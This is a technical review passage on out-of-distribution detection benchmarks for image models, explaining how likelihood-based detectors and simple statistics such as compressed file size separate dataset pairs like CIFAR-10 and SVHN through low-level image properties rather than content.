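# Low-level image statistics as shortcuts in out-of-distribution detection benchmarks

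## Out-of-distribution detection and the dataset pairs used to test it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes will assign any image to one of the ten, even an image that belongs in none of them, and will often give that class a high probability. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies, and the more serious one of a driving system that meets an object absent from its training data and should warn the driver and hand over control.

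To test a detector, researchers need OOD images, which they can easily get from a second public dataset. For example, they train a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and count every image in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, as OOD. The two datasets depict different things, but they also differ in smoothness, colour, texture and how far their files compress. A detector could separate them by any of these properties.

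### Scores, thresholds and two families of detector

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more anomalous inputs, and compares it with a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a common benchmark suite, defines the rule as flagging x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and accepting it otherwise. Most research focuses on how to compute S. A lower λ catches more OOD inputs but also produces more false alarms, so the right value depends on the application.

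One family of detectors computes a score from a classifier that has already been trained. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into one probability per class, summing to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest of these probabilities as the score and treats a low value as evidence that the input is OOD. Many later detectors compute other scores from a trained network's outputs or internal features. All of these methods are called post-hoc because they don't require retraining the network, which matters for a system already in service.

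The other family of methods does not use class labels. A generative model learns the distribution of the training images and assigns any image x a likelihood p(x), the model's probability density at x. Images unlike the training data should have low density, so the negative log-likelihood can serve as the OOD score. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

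### Likelihood and bits per dimension

Training a likelihood model means adjusting its parameters until the average log-likelihood of the training images is as high as possible. The result is a density and not a probability: as Nalisnick and colleagues point out, a probability comes only from integrating the density over a region. Densities over whole images are also absurdly large or small numbers, so papers report bits per dimension instead:

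bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of pixel values. A 32 × 32 colour image has D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Fewer bits means more likely. A model that spread its density evenly over all 256 brightness levels of every value would need 8 bits per dimension for any image whatever. The division by D hides how large the gaps are: a difference of one bit per dimension between two such images is a density ratio of 2 to the power 3,072.

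Four kinds of generative model come up in the work on dataset pairs.

- Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, go through an image value by value, predict each value from the earlier ones, and multiply the predictions together.
- Variational autoencoders (VAEs) explain an image through a hidden code. Their exact likelihood is out of reach in practice, so researchers work with an approximation.
- Normalizing flows, such as Glow and RealNVP, turn an image into a simple random vector through a series of invertible steps, which gives an exact likelihood.
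- Diffusion models add noise to images in small steps and learn to undo it. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extended likelihood-based detection to them.

The formula for flows is worth having, because several explanations of odd likelihoods turn on it:

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The function f is the whole chain of steps, and q is the density of the simple target distribution, usually a Gaussian. The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. An image can therefore get a high likelihood because f maps it to a dense part of the target distribution or because f stretches the space around it a lot.

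### How a dataset-pair test runs

In the test design established by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the experimenter trains a model on the training images of one dataset, then computes scores for that dataset's held-out test images and for images from another dataset. Every image from the second dataset counts as OOD, regardless of its content, and a metric summarises how well the scores separate the two sets. For models trained on CIFAR-10, they used scene photographs and random noise as OOD images. For models trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used handwritten characters, typeface characters and black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs.

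Yang and colleagues stress that the two datasets should have no classes in common. They also describe an alternative from the neighbouring field of open-set recognition, which splits a single dataset by class and holds some classes back as the unknowns. All the images then come from the same source, but the test is small, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an earlier version of the benchmark paper, that such splits represent real-world scenarios less well. Pairs of whole datasets became the norm because whole datasets are free, large and already sorted.

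In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe most of the datasets that recur below. They call MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN toy datasets and say the CIFAR datasets vary more in colour, illumination and background.

| Dataset | What it depicts | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ten classes of animals and vehicles, such as dogs, horses, trucks and airplanes | 32 × 32 colour photographs with varied light and backgrounds |
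| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, with 600 images each | Much like CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers in Google Street View | 32 × 32 colour crops, tight around the digit |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 greyscale, mostly empty black background |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing in ten categories | 28 × 28 greyscale, again with much empty black |
| CelebA | Faces of some 10,000 celebrities | Colour portraits, often in a version that aligns the faces |
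| Textures | Surface patterns | Colour photographs that a pattern fills from edge to edge |
| Places365 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | Colour photographs of whole views, with no single central object |

A model accepts only one image shape, so experimenters convert images that do not fit. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, resized all images to 32 × 32 and copied the single channel of greyscale images three times to match the format of colour images. This conversion leaves its own traces, so a rule that checks only whether the three channels are equal would pick out every MNIST image without recognising digits.

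### AUROC and the false-positive rate

The usual metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

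Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each OOD image with each in-distribution image gives nine pairs. The OOD image at 0.2 scores higher than only the in-distribution image at 0.1, while the OOD images at 0.5 and 0.9 each score higher than all three. The OOD image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 7/9, or about 0.78.

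AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier, and it assigned the predicted digit an average probability of 91%, even though the noise contained no digit. Real digits mostly got even higher probabilities, so the AUROC was still 0.90. The direction of the order also matters. A score with an AUROC of 0.1 is useful if one knows to flip its sign, which raises the AUROC to 0.9.

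The other common metric is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so they set λ to catch 95% of the OOD images and then measure the share of in-distribution images that are also flagged. In the toy example, catching all three OOD images requires λ = 0.2, which also flags two of the three in-distribution images. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Salehi and colleagues instead treat in-distribution images as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

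Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD images at a false-positive rate of 5% raises about fifty false alarms for each one it correctly flags.

### Semantic shift, covariate shift and low-level statistics

Yang and colleagues describe the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. In a semantic shift, P(Y) changes, typically because a new class of object appears. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but the labels do not, so the same classes look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when contrast and brightness differ. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes with separate uses.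 A semantic detector should flag a bicycle if the system has no such category, while a covariate detector should warn that it is now night and that performance on familiar categories may drop.

Most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues, for example, want a blurry photograph of a dog to be classified as a dog and not flagged as OOD. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical image classification, where a system might reject anything that differs from its training data as a precaution.

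Low-level statistics are measurements computed from pixels or small patches without recognising any object, such as brightness, colour, contrast, smoothness and texture. Both semantic and covariate shift can change them. A known car photographed at night changes them a great deal, while an unknown animal on the same road in the same light may hardly change them. Yang and colleagues note that a shift in P(Y) always brings a shift in P(X), and it has to, since a detector has only pixels to work from. In a dataset pair, the subject, camera, framing, lighting and file processing all change at once, so one cannot tell from the AUROC which change the detector responded to.

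### Near-OOD and far-OOD in OpenOOD

OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, divides its test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. When CIFAR-10 is the training data, the near-OOD group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 object classes. The far-OOD group contains MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR. Serrà and colleagues observe that CIFAR-100 shares certain animal and vehicle classes with CIFAR-10, so some of its images are not semantically OOD.

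The CIFAR benchmarks group datasets by content, but Zhang and colleagues note that the far sets differ from CIFAR in low-level statistics as well as in meaning, which makes them easier to detect. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, they found no clear semantic line between near and far, so they grouped the datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors. High far-OOD scores on ImageNet therefore partly result from how the datasets were grouped.

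*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same groups and repeats the remark about low-level statistics. According to the 2023 version of the OpenOOD paper, most OOD datasets used before OpenOOD would fall in the far group, so earlier results come largely from pairs that differ in appearance as well as content.

### A detector that only measures file size

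A shortcut, in this setting, is a cue that separates the test sets but differs from the property that the test should measure. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of the paper's examples is a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The model was largely sorting images by where they came from, which would also produce a high score on a dataset pair.

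A simple detector compresses each image without loss, divides the number of bits by D, and flags the image if the result is small. It has no neural network and cannot recognize objects. Serrà and colleagues measured how well compressed size alone separates CIFAR-10 from other datasets. They counted large files as anomalous and got an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN, which becomes 0.923 if small files are counted as anomalous instead. The same reversal gives 1.000 for MNIST, 0.997 for FashionMNIST, 0.586 for CelebA and 0.517 for CIFAR-100. Uniform random noise barely compresses, so the small-file rule ranks every noise image as less anomalous than the CIFAR-10 images and scores 0.

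So a rule that doesn't use image content scores above 0.9 on one standard dataset pair, but falls to chance when the OOD images are ordinary photographs of other objects. Used with a CIFAR-10 classifier, it would tend to flag an airplane against a clear sky and accept a bicycle in a cluttered street, even though airplanes are a CIFAR-10 class and bicycles are not.

The inference at issue is that a detector with a high AUROC on a dataset pair responds to unfamiliar content. A further step is to expect it to flag an unfamiliar object in front of a working camera. The file-size rule is a counterexample to the first step. It does not prove that any particular published detector works this way, since a detector that responded to content would also score well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Low-level cues can also be legitimate. When the hazard itself changes how the image looks, as nightfall does, brightness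 is a good thing to measure. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about what changes the score. The first strong sign of trouble came when Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs.

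## Measurements of likelihood and simple statistics on dataset pairs

Nalisnick and colleagues tested likelihood as an OOD score using a version of Glow small enough to fit on a single graphics card. It performed nearly as well as the original Glow on CIFAR-10 test images, at 3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35. They trained copies of the smaller model on several datasets and computed bits per dimension for in-distribution and OOD images.

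### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
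| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs, encoding them in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension on average. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, so the density at an average SVHN image is about 2^3,300 times the density at an average CIFAR-10 image. For the model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 dimensions, or about 880 bits per image. Histograms of the likelihoods showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted higher, so a few unusual images did not cause the difference in averages.

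The row for the model trained on SVHN helps explain the size of the gap. That model encodes house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, only a third of a bit less than the model that was not trained on them. Unfamiliarity therefore adds about 1,000 bits per image. But when each dataset has its own model, a CIFAR-10 photograph still takes about 4,300 bits more than an SVHN image. This difference is four times as large as the unfamiliarity penalty and works in the opposite direction.

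Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal on other pairs. A Glow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihood to SVHN, and one trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihood to SVHN and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RealNVP, an earlier flow, also showed the reversal, as did a PixelCNN and a VAE, each tested on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on FashionMNIST against MNIST. These models compute likelihood differently, so a quirk of flows can't fully explain the reversal. Choi and Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in 2018.

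Constant images had the highest likelihood, meaning the fewest bits per dimension. Under the CIFAR-10 model, an image with every pixel set to the mid-grey value 128 had 0.589 bits per dimension. Random pixel values had 15.773, almost twice the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform distribution.

Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting points, but SVHN's likelihood still exceeded CIFAR-10's by nearly the same margin. Early stopping would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. They also split the flow's likelihood into its two terms. SVHN images had slightly lower density under the target Gaussian, but the volume term more than offset this. However, flows with a constant volume term still gave SVHN the higher likelihood.

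The effect disappears when the pair is reversed. Glow gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood when trained on SVHN, and FashionMNIST lower likelihood when trained on MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues show these results only as histograms, but *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (2019) reports numbers for a similar case. Its model, a larger Glow combined with a classifier and trained on SVHN, needed 2.23 bits per dimension on SVHN and 7.03 on CIFAR-10. A model that simply assigned lower likelihood to busier images would also give CIFAR-10 lower likelihood, so this apparently excellent OOD detection is no better evidence of sensitivity to content than the failure in the original direction.

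### File size as a rival to the trained model

Serrà and colleagues widened the comparison to twelve datasets. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for all twelve. Ten were existing image collections. The other two were synthetic, one with images each filled with a single random colour and one with images of uniform random noise.

The table lists the eleven OOD datasets from highest to lowest average likelihood under PixelCNN++. CIFAR-10 falls between SVHN and CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet and the traffic signs are tied. In the AUROCs, low likelihood and large PNG files count as anomalous, so a value near zero means almost every OOD image scores as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images.

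| OOD dataset | Content | AUROC of Glow's likelihood | AUROC of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One colour per image | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals | 0.582 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | Faces | 0.621 | 0.414 |
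| FaceScrub | Faces | 0.646 | 0.452 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Objects and animals | 0.663 | 0.548 |
| TrafficSign | German road signs | 0.609 | 0.356 |
| Noise | Random pixel values | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The order has little to do with how closely each dataset's content resembles CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Greyscale drawings on empty backgrounds come out far more likely than CIFAR-10, while small photographs that share some of its classes come out slightly less likely. The figures around 0.6 are also weaker than they look, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the in-distribution side. Against those, CIFAR-10's own test images already score 0.564 under Glow, only slightly below CIFAR-100's 0.582.

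Across all the datasets, likelihood falls as compressed size rises. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation between the two is between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and on which of three compressors was used. A linear fit to compressed size therefore accounts for 81% to 92% of the variation in likelihood (the square of the correlation). For models trained on FashionMNIST, the correlations are between −0.75 and −0.78, which account for 56% to 61% of the variation.

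Likelihood and PNG file size should be closely linked, since −log₂ p(x) is the length in bits of the optimal code for x under the model. A likelihood model is therefore a compressor tuned to its training data, while PNG is a general-purpose image compressor. Both can encode a flat patch in few bits because each pixel value is easy to predict from its neighbours.

Serrà and colleagues conclude that replacing the likelihood with negative file size would give almost the same result. This is true for MNIST and SVHN. PNG compression is not fitted to CIFAR-10, so if it separates two datasets as well as the trained model does, the model's AUROC is no evidence that it learned anything about CIFAR-10 that matters for the test.

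For other datasets the claim is too strong. Road signs compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.356, yet Glow rates them as less likely, with an AUROC of 0.609. The two face datasets show the same disagreement. In these cases training added something that compressibility lacks. It could be sensitivity to content or to a finer low-level statistic, such as the colours or edges typical of CIFAR-10, and the AUROC can't distinguish the two. The correlation also pools all the datasets, including constant images and pure noise, and these extremes can produce a high correlation even if file size predicts little among ordinary photographs.

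Serrà and colleagues used their finding to build a score that subtracts compressed size from the negative log-likelihood. This score raised the AUROC for SVHN to 0.950 with Glow.

### A mismatch inside SVHN

SVHN's official test split, which researchers normally use as the OOD set, differs from the training split. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID passes two sets of images through a trained classifier, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the summaries. The FID was 3.3 between two separate samples of 10,000 training images, and 16.7 between a sample of training images and a sample of test images. For CIFAR-10, both comparisons gave 5.2.

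The test images also seem to be easier to model. Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on SVHN's training split, and both needed fewer bits per dimension for test images than for training images. When they pooled the two splits and randomly divided them again, the FID between training and test images fell to 3.3, and the test images no longer needed fewer bits. Classifiers did about equally well on the old and new splits, which may be why the mismatch went unnoticed for so long.

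This mismatch should widen the reversal when SVHN is the OOD set, because the test split supplies its simpler images. When SVHN is the training data, the easy test images should make the in-distribution side look more normal and inflate the detector's measured performance. Xiao and colleagues did not score SVHN with a model trained on CIFAR-10, so the size of either effect is unknown. But the mismatch is very unlikely to cause the reversal, which also appears on pairs without SVHN.

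### How easily the datasets come apart

The likelihood models may fail because the two datasets overlap. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10, because its pixel values have roughly the same average and a smaller variance. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that this comparison treats each pixel position separately. A ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same centre as the doughnut and less spread in every direction, but the two don't overlap.

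They tested the overlap by training classifiers to tell the datasets apart. A linear separator multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. One linear separator distinguished MNIST from FashionMNIST without error. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the best linear separator they found misclassified about 18% of CIFAR-10 images and 15% of SVHN images.

A tiny neural network did much better. Just and Ghosal first reduced each image from 3,072 values to 30 with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which the images vary most. In photographs, these are mostly broad areas of light, dark and colour, with no fine detail. The network had one hidden layer of three units and roughly a hundred adjustable numbers. It classified 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

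So the datasets hardly overlap, and a network far too small to recognise horses or digits can tell them apart using only blurred summaries of the images. This rules out the explanation that no better score was possible. It also shows that the pair is an easy test, since almost any competent summary of an image's broad layout would be enough to separate the datasets. However, both classifiers learned from labelled examples of both datasets, whereas an OOD detector has to set its rule without seeing the OOD images.

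### Two incompatible results for a Gaussian

Just and Ghosal also tried density models fitted only to the training data. The simplest was a multivariate Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which captures only how pairs of pixel values vary together. Fitted to CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 1.0 against SVHN. The likelihoods were in the expected order, with a mean log-likelihood of 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 for SVHN. Masked autoregressive flows, which have no convolutions, also reached 1.0. Just and Ghosal concluded that the reversal was mostly an optimisation problem, concentrated in convolutional models such as Glow and PixelCNN++.

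A year later, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) reported the opposite in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They also fitted a Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and treated low likelihood as anomalous, but their AUROC against SVHN was 0.02. The earlier Gaussian detected practically every house number, while theirs gave nearly all of them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's photographs.

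Wang and colleagues do not cite Just and Ghosal, and neither paper explains the conflict. Different pixel scaling can't explain it if both datasets are scaled the same way. A full Gaussian fitted to rescaled data is rescaled too, which shifts every log-likelihood by the same amount and preserves their order. The SVHN split mismatch probably doesn't explain it either, because it makes some house numbers easier than others but would have to turn an almost total failure into a perfect score.

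The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean, where the distance in each direction is measured in units of the training data's spread in that direction. For images like the training data, the squared distance averages about 3,072, one unit per dimension. Just and Ghosal's drop of 204,000 in log-likelihood means that SVHN's squared distance averages around 410,000, so its images lie between eleven and twelve times as far from the mean as CIFAR-10's. This is strange because the Gaussian penalises variation most heavily in directions where CIFAR-10 hardly varies, which for photographs means fine detail, and SVHN's smooth images have little of it.

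Distances this large could arise if the code prepared the two datasets differently, for instance by ordering the colour channels differently when it turned each image into a row of numbers. Neighbouring entries would then no longer be correlated as they are in the Gaussian. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, and the cause remains unexplained. If it did happen, the results showing that the linear rule and the tiny network separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN would also be in doubt.

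Wang and colleagues' figure is the more believable of the two. It agrees with the results for flows, PixelCNNs and VAEs, and their Gaussian also gave SVHN higher likelihood than the training dataset when they fitted it to CelebA (0.03) and to Tiny ImageNet (0.00). The figure suggests that the reversal does not require a deep network.

Just and Ghosal's results on FashionMNIST against MNIST are less extreme, and a fault confined to the colour images would not affect them. The Gaussian scored 0.865, the smaller of two masked autoregressive flows 0.918, and the larger 0.735. A still more flexible flow scored 0.5 and gave MNIST a slightly higher average likelihood than FashionMNIST. The behaviour of likelihood therefore varies with the type of model, and a better fit to the training data did not improve detection.

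Energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, are another partial exception. Earlier papers reported that they assign lower likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues tested one trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.529, which avoids the reversal but is close to chance.

### The white-noise test

To find out whether the failure came from the models or from using likelihood as a score, Wang and colleagues built a different score from the same models. They treat an image as a long sequence of pixel values and compute the score in three steps.

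1. Predict each value from the values before it, using a model fitted to the training data.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value and rescale the remainder, which is called the residual.
3. Measure how strongly the residuals correlate with one another at fixed distances along the sequence.

If the model describes an image well, it has used up the predictable structure, and the residuals are white noise: uncorrelated, with equal variance. In an unfamiliar image some structure remains, so neighbouring residuals still resemble each other. The score is the Box–Pierce statistic from the analysis of time series:

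Q = D × (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

Here ρ_l is the correlation between residuals l steps apart, and a large Q counts as anomalous. In a 32 × 32 colour image stored row by row, the value 96 steps later is the same colour channel of the pixel directly below. Wang and colleagues used only the twelve vertical correlations at multiples of 96 up to 1,200, because correlations at other distances mostly added noise.

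They made the predictions in several ways. The simplest and most revealing method predicts each value as a weighted sum of the earlier ones, which amounts to fitting the same Gaussian whose likelihood had failed. The table compares the two scores.

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC of the Gaussian's likelihood | AUROC of the white-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.67 |
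| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The Gaussian contained enough information to separate the datasets, but its likelihood was a poor score for separating them. When a deep autoregressive model replaced the weighted sums, the white-noise test scored 0.83 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the model's likelihood scored 0.16. So a reversed likelihood does not prove that a model has failed to learn its training distribution.

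In the same table, a weighted sum of pixel values yields AUROCs of 0.90 or more on five of the six pairs, even though it can't represent a dog or a digit. Wang and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests mostly reflect low-level differences between the datasets.

To check this, they kept CIFAR-10 as the training data and took the OOD images from CIFAR-100, leaving out its vehicles and all its animals except insects. Both datasets come from the same larger collection of small web photographs, so their images look alike, but their classes differ. The linear white-noise test fell from 0.95 on SVHN to 0.60, and the deep autoregressive version fell from 0.83 to 0.58. Applying the linear test to what was left after removing a VAE's reconstruction gave 0.84 or 0.80, depending on the size of the VAE's code. The VAE had evidently captured something the other models did not, even though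 its own likelihood scored only 0.51 and 0.59.

That advantage did not carry over to three further tests on generated images. The training images blended two classes, such as a bus and a vending machine, and the OOD images showed only one of the two against similar backgrounds. The VAE version scored between 0.65 and 0.76, and no score was best in all three tests. These results are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-100 ones because the blends are odd training data and the differences in content are smaller.

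### Evidence from diffusion models and recent work

Most of these measurements date from 2018 to 2020. Diffusion models have since largely replaced flows for image generation, but they have the same problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* compares the loss, from which the model's approximate likelihood is computed, at every level of added noise. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had lower loss on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 at all levels. A model trained on FashionMNIST had lower loss on MNIST than on FashionMNIST only at low noise levels, where fine detail matters most. The paper also lists an AUROC of 0.941 for the full loss on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This seems consistent with the lower loss on SVHN only if low loss was counted as anomalous, in which case counting high loss as anomalous would give an AUROC of 0.059.

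*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It ranks CIFAR-10's test images by estimated density. Flows, autoregressive models and diffusion models often agree on the order, as do some networks trained only to produce useful image features. The images with the highest estimated density tend to have smooth backgrounds, large uniform regions and little intricate detail. This partly answers the doubt about the pooled correlation, because the pattern appears within a single dataset of ordinary photographs, with no constant or noise images to widen the range.

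Researchers still treat the reversal as an open problem for flows. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes perturbing the inputs to counter it, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) names it as the reason flows do worse at OOD detection than methods designed for the task. Both papers introduce the problem with Nalisnick and colleagues' original finding.

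*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a contrary result using latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. One of its likelihood scores ranked among the top four of all the detectors compared, with CIFAR-10 as training data and both near and far OOD sets. A code that discards much of the fine detail may also discard much of what lets a smooth image be encoded in few bits. So the reversal persists in models that assign density to pixels, but it doesn't occur with every likelihood.

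### Available cues and used cues

File size, thirty broad patterns of light and colour, and twelve vertical correlations each separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC or accuracy above 0.9. A detector that reaches 0.95 on this pair could be using any of these, a combination of them, or the digits in the SVHN images. Measuring more statistics would add possible explanations without showing which one the detector uses.

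A likelihood score can also fail to reflect a cue that is present in the pixels. In Just and Ghosal's results, a hundred adjustable parameters are enough to tell the datasets apart, yet Glow's likelihood, computed by a far larger network, puts them in the wrong order more than nine times out of ten.

Correlation is stronger evidence because it compares two scores image by image. But simple images in these collections also tend to share a subject: the greyscale images show characters or clothing, and the tight, smooth colour crops show digits. A score that responded to subject matter would therefore also correlate with file size to some extent. To separate subject from simplicity, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. Serrà and colleagues did this by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks, and Nalisnick and colleagues did it by pulling the pixel values of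 photographs towards grey.

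## Experiments that alter the images or the generative model

Serrà and colleagues began with images of uniform random noise, which have no subject that could influence a score. They divided each image into square blocks, filled each block with its average colour, and computed the image's likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The blocks ranged from one pixel wide, which leaves the noise unchanged, to 32 pixels wide, which turns the whole image into a single colour. Likelihood rose steadily as they repeatedly doubled the block width from 1 to 32 pixels, and PixelCNN++ gave similar results.

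Because nothing else differed between the images, the averaging must have caused the rise. But averaging both makes the pixels within a block equal and lowers the contrast between blocks, since the average of many random values lies close to mid-grey. Pixel values in the original noise have a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels, which falls to about 5 with blocks 16 pixels wide. The experiment can't show how much of the rise comes from smoothness and how much from low contrast.

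Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by pulling every pixel value towards mid-grey, which left the outlines in place. The likelihood of both sets of images rose. A Gaussian model gives a sense of the scale. If its mean image is close to plain grey, halving a typical training image's contrast cuts its squared distance from the mean to a quarter and raises its log-likelihood by about 0.54 bits per dimension. That is about half the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow, even though the image still shows the same object.

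Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, simplified CIFAR-10 photographs by block averaging and made them more complex by adding noise. They tested five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10. In all five, simpler versions of a photograph had higher density under the flow's target distribution. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term, which is the other part of the likelihood, was also higher for simpler versions.

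### Exchanging amplitude and phase

Averaging an image heavily enough destroys its subject as well as its detail. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, kept the subject of one image but gave it the smoothness of another.

The method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The amplitudes determine how much broad shading and fine detail the image contains, while the phases determine where things are, because an edge appears where many waves line up. The experiment has four steps.

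1. Transform two images, A and B, and separate the amplitudes from the phases.
2. Combine the amplitudes of A with the phases of B.
3. Apply the inverse transform to get a new image.
4. Compute the new image's likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and compare it with the likelihoods of A and B.

The new image looks much more like B, which supplied the recognisable content, but its likelihood follows that of A, which supplied the amplitudes. Across CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, the Spearman rank correlation between the new image's likelihood and A's was above 0.8, while its correlation with B's was below 0.05.

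This is the most direct evidence that likelihood responds to low-level statistics independently of content, but it has two weaknesses. The mixed images are not natural photographs, so a flow might treat them differently. Content could also have a small effect despite the near-zero correlation, because differences in smoothness can change an image's likelihood by thousands of bits, enough to mask such an effect. The result therefore shows that content hardly affects the ranking, which determines AUROC, but not whether it affects the likelihood at all.

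### Small patches and different training sets

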